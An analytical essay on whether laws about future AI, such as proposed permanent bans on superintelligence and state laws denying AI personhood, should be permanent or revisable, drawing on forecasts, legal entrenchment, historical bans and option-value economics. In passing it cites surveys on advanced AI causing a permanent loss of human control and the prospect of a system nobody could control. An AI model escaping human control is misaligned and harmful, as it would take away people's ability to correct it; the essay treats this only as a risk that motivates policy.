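# Permanent bans and revisable rules for AI whose capabilities and moral status are unknown

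## What lawmakers do not know about future AI

Most law about artificial intelligence (AI) deals with systems that people already use. But lawmakers in the United States have begun to write rules, some with no end date, about AI that nobody has built yet.

Some bills would outlaw artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced a bill that would permanently ban its development and deployment (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

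Other laws deny that an AI system can ever be a legal person, meaning a holder of legal rights or duties, as a company is. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted such laws. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that at least nine state legislatures have introduced or passed laws on AI personhood or consciousness, none with an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review.

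Lawmakers who vote to ban superintelligence permanently are guessing what future AI will be able to do. A permanent ban on AI personhood rests partly on a guess about moral status, which is whether an AI system could ever have interests that count for their own sake. Moral status is only part of the question because companies are legal persons even though nobody thinks they are conscious. Both guesses are shaky, for different reasons, and evidence may improve one much sooner than the other.

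### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserves the word "risk" for cases where we know the spread of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. An insurer cannot tell which of ten thousand houses will burn this year, but it knows roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so close to unique that no such group exists. A cook who opens the first restaurant in a village can guess her chances but has no record of earlier restaurants to check her guess against.

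Knight also noticed how easily people lose sight of the difference. When judging a single case, they express their opinion as odds and then feel about it as they would about any other odds. An expert's 10 percent for an unprecedented event therefore looks just like an insurer's 10 percent, though only the insurer's figure is based on counted cases. Over many decisions this may do little harm, since errors tend to offset one another. Knight made an exception for decisions in which a person's whole fortune or life is at stake, and supporters of a superintelligence ban think they face such a decision.

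Under deep uncertainty, the people deciding cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. A couple wondering whether to emigrate with small children might picture different lives abroad and disagree about how likely each one is, and one might care most about money while the other cares most about the grandparents. RAND, a research institute that develops methods for such decisions, adds in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* that experts may also not share a model of how the system works.

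AI fits this description well. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause, before 2050, human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group declined to give a number because, they said, far too little is known. Knight's distinction would lead one to expect this last answer.

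A larger survey also found widely varying estimates. The research group AI Impacts put a similar question, without the 2050 deadline, to researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports their answers from December 2024. The median was 10 percent, the mean was about 18, and a quarter of respondents gave at least 25. The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues. Even so, a better sample would be very unlikely to show a consensus on pace.

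### Forecasts of capability that differ by decades

In an October 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away. His estimate deserves some skepticism because he builds the technology and has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take it more seriously.

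The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys expect AGI about two decades later than Hassabis does. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, expect it in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Some of the gap between Hassabis and the panel may come from this demanding definition rather than from disagreement about where the technology is heading.

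Wording alone can produce an even larger gap. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers saw a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The two questions sound nearly alike, but the answers are 56 years apart, and Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why. The date for tasks has also moved a good deal, from 2061 when AI Impacts first asked in 2016 to 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

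The wide range of AGI forecasts matters for legislation because it leaves lawmakers unsure when a ban would start to restrict companies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. Under that definition, the arrival of AGI is roughly when the ban would start to forbid something a company could otherwise build. A senator who asks for that date could hear 2028, 2042, 2050 or 2098 from people with some claim to expertise.

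Recent errors in forecasting AI progress have mostly been underestimates. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, uses to test AI systems. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI systems would score 32 percent on it by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they reached 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The AI Impacts respondents did worse on a related question. Their median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was around 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have yet to confirm the solution, which could take years.

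Todd, who assesses his own forecasts along with everyone else's, also records that a cautious prediction was right. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. AI test scores can rise quickly while the effects that legislators worry about or hope for barely change.

Testing can at least reduce ignorance about what AI can do. In August 2025 people had to predict how well AI would do on FrontierMath a year later, and now they can look up the score. Testing each new system answers some questions of this kind, though the next system raises new ones. Superintelligence is harder to test because the decisive test would be to build it, which the bills would forbid.

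### Whether an AI system could have experiences

Many ethical theories make subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from a point of view of one's own, a condition of moral status. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 how likely it was that AI systems had this capacity already, or would have it by later dates. They also asked how likely it was that AI would never have it. The median answers were these:

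| Group | Already in 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. For 2034, the researchers' answers had a mean of 34 percent and a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Dreksler and colleagues also asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent. The median answer was 2050 in both groups, but respondents could not answer "never", which may have made the dates earlier.

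The Regulatory Review reports that the 582 researchers gave a median estimate of 25 to 30 percent for "inner experience" within a decade. The researchers' median for 2034 is 25 percent and the public's is 30 percent, so the range probably combines the two groups' medians. The error makes little difference to the Review's argument.

These figures are weak evidence about the future. Only 6.2 percent of the researchers who received the invitation took part, and publishing on machine learning does not make someone an expert on consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues themselves regard the forecasts as a better guide to present attitudes than to what will happen.

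People disagree about what would count as evidence that an AI has subjective experience. Suppose that in 2030 an AI system works as a therapist and does it as well as a person. Most of the public in the survey thought that such work requires subjective experience, so they would have a reason to think that the system feels something. The researchers mostly disagreed. There was no task on the list, including therapy, that a majority of them thought an AI would need subjective experience to perform, so the system's success would not change their view.

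Specialists, too, disagree about whether machines will have subjective experience and about how to define and detect it. Measurements of an AI model's internal workings can count for or against its being conscious if consciousness depends on how a system processes information, but they cannot count in its favour if consciousness requires a living body. For example, in April 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published work on emotion-like structures inside a model. They said these structures causally drive the model's behaviour, but that the findings do not show whether it feels anything. Results like this could accumulate for years without narrowing the range of views.

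A legislature that declares AI permanently non-conscious cannot count on a future experiment to show whether it was right, whereas a forecaster can check a prediction against next year's benchmark scores. Testing for consciousness may become easier, since theories could converge and some researchers have proposed technical indicators to look for in AI systems. But an indicator persuades only those who accept the theory behind it. Both groups in the survey gave a median estimate of 60 percent, only somewhat better than even, for the chance that people could recognize experiences in a system that had them.

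### Four kinds of rule

A permanent ban is a prohibition with no end date, no duty to review it and no condition for lifting it. If Congress passed the superintelligence ban, any later Congress could still repeal it in the ordinary way, but nothing in the law would require Congress to vote on it again.

A moratorium is a ban that ends on a date or when a stated event occurs. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centres until lawmakers enact protections for the public against the dangers of AI. His later proposal with Casar also includes a moratorium. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that, alongside the permanent ban, he wants to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules.

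A conditional ban stays in force until stated conditions are met. For example, a law might forbid systems above some level of capability until an independent body accepts a proof that they are safe. A moratorium with an end date expires even if nobody has learned anything by then, whereas a conditional ban continues. If no one can ever meet the condition, the ban works like a permanent one.

A revisable rule, the broadest of the four categories, includes an occasion or procedure for changing it. Moratoria and conditional bans are revisable rules, and so is an open-ended ban that the legislature must revisit every few years. The Regulatory Review proposes adding a ten-year limit to a bill on AI consciousness that the Oklahoma House passed by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill would still bar AI personhood from the first day, but legislators would have to reauthorize it after ten years or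 let it lapse. A revisable rule can therefore be as strict as a permanent ban while it is in force.

Lawmakers cannot choose between permanent bans and revisable rules on the basis of uncertainty alone, because similar uncertainty has led people to incompatible conclusions. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) assumes profound uncertainty about what transformative AI will be able to do, and concludes that governments should avoid overregulating now while quickly building the institutions and legal powers to act later. Sanders points out that the heads of the AI companies admit they do not fully understand their own technology, and concludes that Congress should permanently ban superintelligence.

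A ban that Congress had to renew every ten years would forbid just as much in its first decade as a permanent one. After that, the permanent ban would stay in force with no required review, whatever people had learned by then. Its supporters want this, but it is also the ban's main drawback. Whether a permanent ban is better than a renewable one therefore depends on some further fact about the technology or about how legislatures behave.

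## What makes a law hard to undo

A later Congress could repeal the proposed ban on superintelligence if it were an ordinary statute, but removing it from the U.S. Constitution would require the agreement of three-quarters of the states. A rule is entrenched to the extent that the law makes it harder to change than an ordinary statute. Practical obstacles have also kept some rules in force for decades, even though they were legally easy to change.

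### From agency rules to unamendable clauses

In principle, the easiest rules to undo are those that agencies write under powers the legislature has given them. A US agency can replace its own rule without a vote in Congress, but it must publish a draft, consider public comments and give reasons that would survive a lawsuit.

To undo an ordinary statute, the legislature must pass another one. In the United States, this takes majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes it.

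A statute that also binds the courts prevents judges from changing the law themselves. Judges sometimes develop the law case by case where no statute prevents it, and a judge could in principle treat a future AI system as a legal person. Utah's statute barring AI from legal personhood rules this out, although the legislature can still repeal it by an ordinary vote. Opponents can also ask a court to strike it down. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animal rights, has challenged the Utah law as a breach of the separation of powers, and The Regulatory Review described the case as pending.

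Treaties add obligations owed to other governments. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention commits each party "never in any circumstance" to develop or stockpile biological weapons (text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative). Article XIII gives the convention unlimited duration but lets any party leave on three months' notice (English text in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972). The departing state must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council which extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but it decides for itself whether they have. The convention has 189 parties (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). Leaving would alert nearly every other government that the state might want biological weapons, which probably deters withdrawal more than the notice period does.

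A US constitutional amendment normally needs approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block one. Repealing an amendment requires another amendment.

Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, bars any amendment to some of its principles. These include the principles of Article 20, which makes Germany a democratic federal state, and of Article 1, which begins "Human dignity shall be inviolable" in the Constitute Project's translation, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*. However, under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when a new constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers dispute whether the new constitution would have to keep the protected principles, though no clause can physically prevent people from replacing the whole document.

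### Whether a legislature can bind its successors

American courts do not let a legislature entrench an ordinary statute by writing into it that nobody may repeal it. The principle that one legislature may not bind its successors goes back at least to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, and *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule 2002) describes how the Supreme Court has applied it. An Ohio statute had "permanently established" Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County, but the Court held in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) that this could not bind a later legislature. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), it avoided the question through its interpretation of a law that had "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington to Rock Creek Park. When two statutes conflict and judges cannot reconcile them, the later one prevails. Calling a superintelligence ban permanent would therefore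 give it no legal protection against repeal.

A legislature can still make it expensive for its successors to change policy. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts with several financial institutions.

Posner and Vermeule think that American law should drop the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles in the park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. A later legislature could repeal the two-thirds requirement by simple majority and then repeal the ban. But the drafters can prevent this by making the requirement apply to itself, so Posner and Vermeule consider entrenchment logically possible. They also think it can be useful. For example, a government might borrow more cheaply if its creditors knew that only a supermajority could repudiate the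 debt. By the same reasoning, an entrenched ban on superintelligence would give investors less reason to fund a laboratory in the hope of an early repeal.

The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport had already given a reason for keeping the principle. In a 1995 passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), they argue that a measure stopping a later legislature from acting works as a constitutional restraint. Article V of the Constitution sets out how to create such restraints, and passing an ordinary statute is not one of the ways. Posner and Vermeule come close to granting the first point when they compare an entrenching statute to a "mini-constitution".

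McGinnis and Rappaport seem to have the stronger argument, at least for a policy as contested as AI. If entrenchment were lawful, 51 senators could pass a rule that would take 67 votes to repeal, and a narrow majority could lock in its guess about a technology that nobody has seen. Posner and Vermeule themselves observe that different policies need different mixes of stability and flexibility. Where Congress wants more flexibility, they note, it adds sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Deep uncertainty about future AI seems like a reason for more flexibility. A supporter of the superintelligence ban could answer that investors and rival governments would take the ban seriously only if they expected it to last.

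### Why repealable laws survive

Many laws last because of politics rather than legal form. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a supermajority requirement, from functional entrenchment, in which a law's supporters change political conditions so that repeal is unlikely.

Laws are hard to undo partly because of veto points, the people or bodies that can each stop a change by refusing to agree. Passing a federal statute usually takes a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's approval, and repealing it takes the same. Suppose 70 senators vote for a ban on superintelligence in 2027, and by 2035 only 42 still support it. The ban survives because 42 senators are enough to prevent a vote on repeal.

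People also build their plans and careers around a rule. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines a theory by the legal scholar William Eskridge and the political scientist John Ferejohn that certain important statutes grow out of successful social movements and become entrenched along with the agencies that carry them out. A superintelligence ban with its own regulator would give the regulator's staff a reason to defend the ban. A ban can also weaken its opponents by putting them out of business. A superintelligence ban would probably do this less than other bans, because AI companies could keep selling less capable systems and would still have the money and motive to lobby for repeal.

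A rule can even stop the research that would show whether the rule is still needed. People often cite an American law on gun-violence research as an example, though the record is more complicated than the usual account.

### What became of four bans

Of the four, Prohibition had the strongest legal form and was the first to be undone. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks in the United States from January 1920. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, one of its main sponsors, said repeal had about as much chance as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states ratified repeal in December 1933, just under 14 years after Prohibition began. By then the Depression had made governments eager for liquor taxes and jobs. Congress had also sent repeal to specially elected state conventions instead of legislatures,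 where the temperance lobby was strong, and ratification took less than ten months.

In March 1933, before Prohibition was repealed, Congress legalized beer with up to 3.2 percent alcohol by declaring that such beer was not intoxicating. Posner and Vermeule describe a similar evasion, in which a legislature gets around a ban on bicycles by renaming the newer ones "shmicycles". Whoever controls the definition of superintelligence could weaken a ban on it in the same way, without repealing any of it.

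The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land has a much weaker legal form but has lasted far longer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it as an agency rule in 1973. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, the thunder-like crack people hear when an aircraft flies faster than sound, so the agency banned the speed itself. It already acknowledged that aircraft might someday fly that fast without a boom reaching the ground, and it offered special flight authorizations partly so that future aircraft could show this. In 1990 it proposed takeoff and landing noise limits for supersonic aircraft, but withdrew them four years later because it wanted more research.

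In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on civil supersonic flight over land. The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the agency did not publish a proposal until 2 July 2026. The proposal would allow such flights if the pressure of the boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. The FAA took comments until 17 August and does not appear to have issued a final rule by early October, so the ban still seems to be in force after 53 years. Congress has not removed it either. A bill that would require the FAA to allow these flights was waiting for the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

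The ban lasted so long partly because few companies were trying to build supersonic airliners for much of that time, so there was little interest in lifting it. The wording also mattered, because the FAA wanted to prevent noise but used speed as a stand-in for it. The rule therefore went on forbidding quiet supersonic flight after engineers had found ways to achieve it. A ban on AI that used computing power as a stand-in for danger could similarly remain in force after the reason for it no longer applied.

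The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is closer to the superintelligence bills because lawmakers adopted it before anyone could break it. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Laboratories came close to the limit only in 2016, when researchers kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Once the rule blocked experiments that scientists could otherwise do, they pressed for a change. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines scientists in many countries follow, stopped prohibiting longer experiments and opened them to case-by-case review. This did not change the British statute, which only Parliament could amend.

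The fourth ban is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, a clause in a spending bill that barred the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It did not forbid research on gun violence, but The Regulatory Review reports that, without any enforcement, funding for that research fell by 96 percent and "the drought lasted 24 years". It compares the amendment to the exclusion laws, which might lead officials to treat the question of AI consciousness as settled.

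The 96 percent figure is about right for the CDC but not for the whole field. The Center for American Progress (2016), which opposed the restriction, got it by comparing the CDC's average yearly funding for research on preventing firearm injuries in 2009–2012 with that in 1993–1996. Everytown for Gun Safety's *CDC funding for gun injury prevention fell by 92 percent* uses the agency's own budget data, which show funding of $3,211,557 in 1996 and $269,398 in 2019. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* that the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, kept funding studies of gun crime.

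The 24-year figure is also roughly right only for the CDC. Lin and colleagues date the return of funding from the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to 2019, after about two decades. But Congress did not extend similar language to the NIH until 2011, and according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the NIH funded three firearm studies after President Obama asked agencies in 2013 to resume the work.

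The claim that no enforcement was needed is more misleading. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* also reports that Congress cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had been spending on firearm research, which Giffords' *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding* puts at $2.6 million. The CDC therefore lost money as well as receiving a warning. Exclusion laws leave research budgets alone, as The Regulatory Review acknowledges, so the Dickey Amendment is weak evidence that such laws would have a similar effect.

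Whether the research itself declined depends on the measure. Gun-control campaigners claimed that academic publishing on firearm violence fell by 60 percent between 1996 and 2010. Lott (2019), a researcher critical of gun control, objects in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, a statement to a House subcommittee, that this was a fall in the share of all research. By his count, the number of medical journal articles on firearms stayed roughly flat from 1996 to 2012, and only 3.2 percent of those published between 1992 and 2013 had federal funding. The two claims are compatible, because Lott also reports that medical articles of all kinds increased by 133 percent from 1996 to 2012, and a flat count would then mean a fall in share of about 57 percent.

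The Dickey Amendment was also very easy to end. It was part of a yearly spending bill and would have lapsed if Congress had left it out even once, but Giffords notes that Congress has included it every year since 1997. Dickey later told HuffPost that he regretted how it had stopped the research, but lawmakers kept the clause and clarified in 2018 that it did not prohibit research. Congress can evidently renew an expiring law every year out of routine, without anyone reconsidering it.

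Funding returned faster than researchers could recover the knowledge lost in the meantime. According to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, the CDC and the NIH awarded more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022, but researchers still had to work with the fragmented data left by the long funding gap.

In these cases, legal rank was a poor guide to how long a ban lasted. The constitutional amendment was repealed in under 14 years, while the agency rule has lasted 53 years and the clause that expires every year has been renewed for about 30. Four well-known cases cannot establish a general pattern, but they suggest that a ban ends sooner when many people miss what it prohibits. Millions of Americans missed alcohol, but hardly anyone missed supersonic flights, since few had ever taken one. Most voters would not miss superintelligence either, though companies that had invested heavily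 in building it would.

### Reversible laws and irreversible acts

A legislature may be able to repeal a law but not repair what happened while it was in force. The table simplifies repeal and repair to yes-or-no questions.

| | People can reverse the consequences | Nobody can reverse the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawmakers can easily undo the law** | The FAA permits supersonic flights. If they prove too noisy, it can stop them and the noise ends. | A statute permits logging in an ancient forest. Repeal saves only the trees still standing. |
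| **Lawmakers can hardly undo the law** | The Constitution bans alcohol. After repeal, brewers and distillers can start again. | A constitution bans a medicine that turns out to work. Some patients die before the ban ends. |

If the supporters of a superintelligence ban are right about the danger, leaving superintelligence legal is like permitting the logging. Congress could outlaw superintelligence at any time, but a ban would be useless once a company had built a system that nobody could control. People could still build superintelligence after a ban was repealed, but the ban could also do permanent harm. If superintelligence would have led to a cure for a fatal disease, repealing the ban would not help the patients who had already died of it.

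## The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. For example, a town that leaves a forest standing this year can still log it next year, but it loses that choice if it logs the forest now. People have used the idea to argue against passing AI laws, though it can also support a temporary ban.

### Farmland and factories

The theory comes from the economics of conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher addressed a complaint that pollution studies treated uncertain damage as certain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

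Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the model in its simplest form. In each of two periods, a planner decides whether to build on a piece of land or leave it alone. Building is irreversible, so a planner who builds in the first period has no decision left to make in the second. The planner learns only at the start of the second period how much people will then value the building or the untouched land.

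Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, usually replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average and picked the plan with the higher total. This method ignores that a planner who has left the land alone can learn what the benefits are before deciding whether to build. If B is the benefit of building in the second period, measured against leaving the land alone, that planner can expect E[max(B, 0)], the average benefit from making the better choice in each case. A planner who must go by the average can expect only max(E[B], 0). The first amount is never smaller, and the difference is called quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on risk aversion.

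Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment applies the same logic to companies. In the version Fisher describes, a firm is deciding whether to build a factory when next year's price is uncertain. Suppose the factory costs $1 million and would earn $100,000 this year. From next year it would earn either $150,000 or $50,000 a year forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now has an expected profit of $100,000, so by a conventional calculation the firm should build. But if it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit in today's money is about $295,000.

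McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, showed that a firm should not invest as soon as the benefits exceed the costs. In their simulations, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs, even under fairly ordinary assumptions.

### An AI system that may be safe or harmful

Suppose a legislature must decide whether to ban a new class of AI system. There is a 0.6 probability that the system is safe and worth +10 in each period of use, and a 0.4 probability that it is harmful and worth −10. A banned system is worth 0. After the first period, everyone learns whether the system is safe, even if it was banned, and the legislature acts on that knowledge if the law still allows it to. The two periods count equally.

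Using the system without knowing whether it is safe has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 per period. Once it knows, a legislature that is free to choose will permit a safe system and ban a harmful one, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 per period.

| Rule | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that the legislature can withdraw | 2 | 6 | 8 |
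| One-period ban | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Permission that nobody can withdraw | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The legislature should permit the system now if it can withdraw permission later, and ban it for one period if it can't. In the second case, a legislature that ignored the chance to learn would wrongly choose irrevocable permission. It would value that permission at 4 and the one-period ban at only 2, since it would expect to permit the system in period two based on the average.

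Learning the truth thus raises the value of the one-period ban from 2 to 6, and this gain of 4 is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. But the ban also gives up an expected benefit of 2 in period one, so its advantage over irrevocable permission is only 2, which corresponds to Dixit and Pindyck's measure. Fisher's argument that the two measures are equivalent does not hold in this example, because his algebra cancels terms that do not cancel here. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, given a decision to preserve, from the net value of preserving. Legislators need the net value because it includes both what they gain by waiting and what they give up.

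The probability of 0.6 is invented, and under deep uncertainty people would disagree about it. Someone who put the chance of safety at 0.4 would value the withdrawable permission at 2, the one-period ban at 4 and the irrevocable permission at −4. The withdrawable permission is better than the one-period ban if the system is more likely safe than harmful, and worse if harm is more likely. Disagreement about the probability therefore affects whether to ban the system at first, but the permanent ban is worse than the one-period ban as long as there is any chance that the system is safe.

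A supporter of permanent bans therefore has to reject some other part of the example. They might say that the harm could be far larger than 10 or could outlast the permission, that we will not learn the truth in time, or that a later legislature might lift the ban by mistake. All three objections are reasonable in the case of superintelligence.

### What the value depends on

Keeping a choice open is valuable only if people will learn something, the choice is hard to undo, and someone can act on the lesson. The OECD says that quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. Fisher adds that waiting is useful only because people can learn in the meantime and still choose differently.

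In the example, the legislature learns the truth after one period even if nobody has used the system. This is learning by waiting, and it may happen if researchers can test the system in a laboratory or watch another country use it. But sometimes people can learn the truth only by using the technology, which is learning by doing. The legislature would then learn nothing from a one-period ban. The ban would be worth 2, half as much as irrevocable permission, because the legislature would face the same gamble one period later.

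A small trial can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose the legislature allowed a tenth of the normal use in period one, and this was enough to reveal the truth. The trial would have an expected value of 0.2 and the informed choice afterwards would add 6, for a total of 6.2. This is better than both the one-period ban and irrevocable permission, provided that the legislature could stop the trial. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar conclusion about companies adopting AI. In his model, a pilot is better than waiting if and only if the expected value of the skills the company gains exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and his model leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. A hospital could stop a pilot of a diagnostic tool, but a pilot of superintelligence might be as dangerous as full use.

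It matters how hard each choice is to undo. The OECD points out that people can lose benefits permanently, but can also spend money they can't recover on preventing that loss. The usual example is a fishing fleet, because the boats are hard to use for anything else. In the AI example, a company might spend heavily on a system and then lose its investment when the legislature withdrew permission. If society lost 3 this way whenever the system turned out to be harmful, the value of withdrawable permission would fall by 0.4 × 3, from 8 to 6.8. It would fall further if lawmakers also had to compensate people the system had already injured.

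The legislature may also fail to act on what it learns. Suppose that when the system is safe, the legislature lifts the ban only with probability q. The one-period ban is then worth 6q. If q is 0.9, the ban is worth 5.4, which is still more than the 4 from irrevocable permission. If q is below two-thirds, the ban is so likely to last that the legislature would do better to permit the system forever and accept the 40 percent chance of harm. Supporters of a moratorium therefore need to show that lawmakers would end it, and the ban on supersonic flight over land, still in force after 53 years, is a reason to doubt that they would.

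### When the prospect of learning favours commitment

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that people who expect to learn more later should be more cautious today in some choices but not in others.

The prospect of better information favours keeping a choice open when the choice is all or nothing and one option fixes the future completely. It gives someone who already prefers not to commit no reason to change their mind, since they couldn't use the information after committing. Whether this supports a ban depends on which option is irreversible. The prospect of learning favours holding back an AI system that nobody could recall once it was released. It would also favour leaving a system legal, or banning it by ordinary statute, over a constitutional ban if nobody could repeal that ban.

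Many choices are a matter of degree, though, and then the answer can change. In one of Epstein's examples, a person decides how much to save now, and will learn more about the return on investments before deciding how much to invest next period. She might save more now, so that she has more money to invest if the news is good. But she might also save less, because better information will let her make more of whatever she has saved, and she can worry less about the future. Epstein measures her aversion to risk with a number that is constant at all levels of wealth. The prospect of more information makes her save more if this number is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

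In another of his examples, a company faces a similar problem. It must buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but it can hire workers later, when it has a better idea of the price. The prospect of better information may lead it to buy more machines or fewer, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines.

Epstein's general condition concerns the marginal benefit of a larger first step. Let x be the size of the step, and let J(x, b) be the best result the person can expect after taking it, given the beliefs b they hold once the news arrives. The marginal benefit is the rate at which J rises as x increases. If a graph of the marginal benefit against b curves like a bowl (is convex), the prospect of better information makes the best first step larger or leaves it unchanged. If the graph curves like a dome (is concave), the prospect makes the best first step smaller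 or leaves it unchanged. If it does neither, the effect can go in either direction. Better information spreads people's eventual beliefs further apart, which raises the average marginal benefit when the graph is bowl-shaped.

For a planner deciding how much farmland to turn into highway, the condition gives the intuitive answer that the more they expect to learn about the value of farms and roads, the less land they should pave now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that such cases are more common than economists had generally recognized. It also finds that the effect fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. This fits the savings example, where high risk aversion goes with that unwillingness.

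Most AI rules are also a matter of degree. Suppose a regulator must decide how many hospitals may use an AI system for diagnosis, and expects a much better safety test next year. It might allow only a few hospitals now, so that there is less to undo if the system does badly on the test. Or it might allow more, because the test will catch problems before they do much damage. Epstein's result means that the regulator has to work out how the better test would change the value of allowing each additional hospital, because expecting to know more next year could support either choice.

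### When a legislature should wait

As with building the factory, the money and time spent drafting a bill, negotiating it and setting up an agency can't be recovered if the law turns out badly. In a 2004 model by Francesco Parisi, Vincy Fon and Nita Ghei, this is one reason for lawmakers to delay. *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, by Fagan and Khan, summarises the model as favouring delay to the extent that the costs of making the law are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be more valuable later, and its immediate benefits are small.

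How well these conditions fit the superintelligence ban depends largely on which forecast is right. If superintelligence is decades away, as the median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI suggests, the ban would prevent very little in the next few years, and Congress could write a better one later. If Hassabis is right about 2028 or 2029, the ban's immediate benefits could be very large. The costs of making the law are sunk either way. It is harder to say whether the legal environment is becoming more certain.

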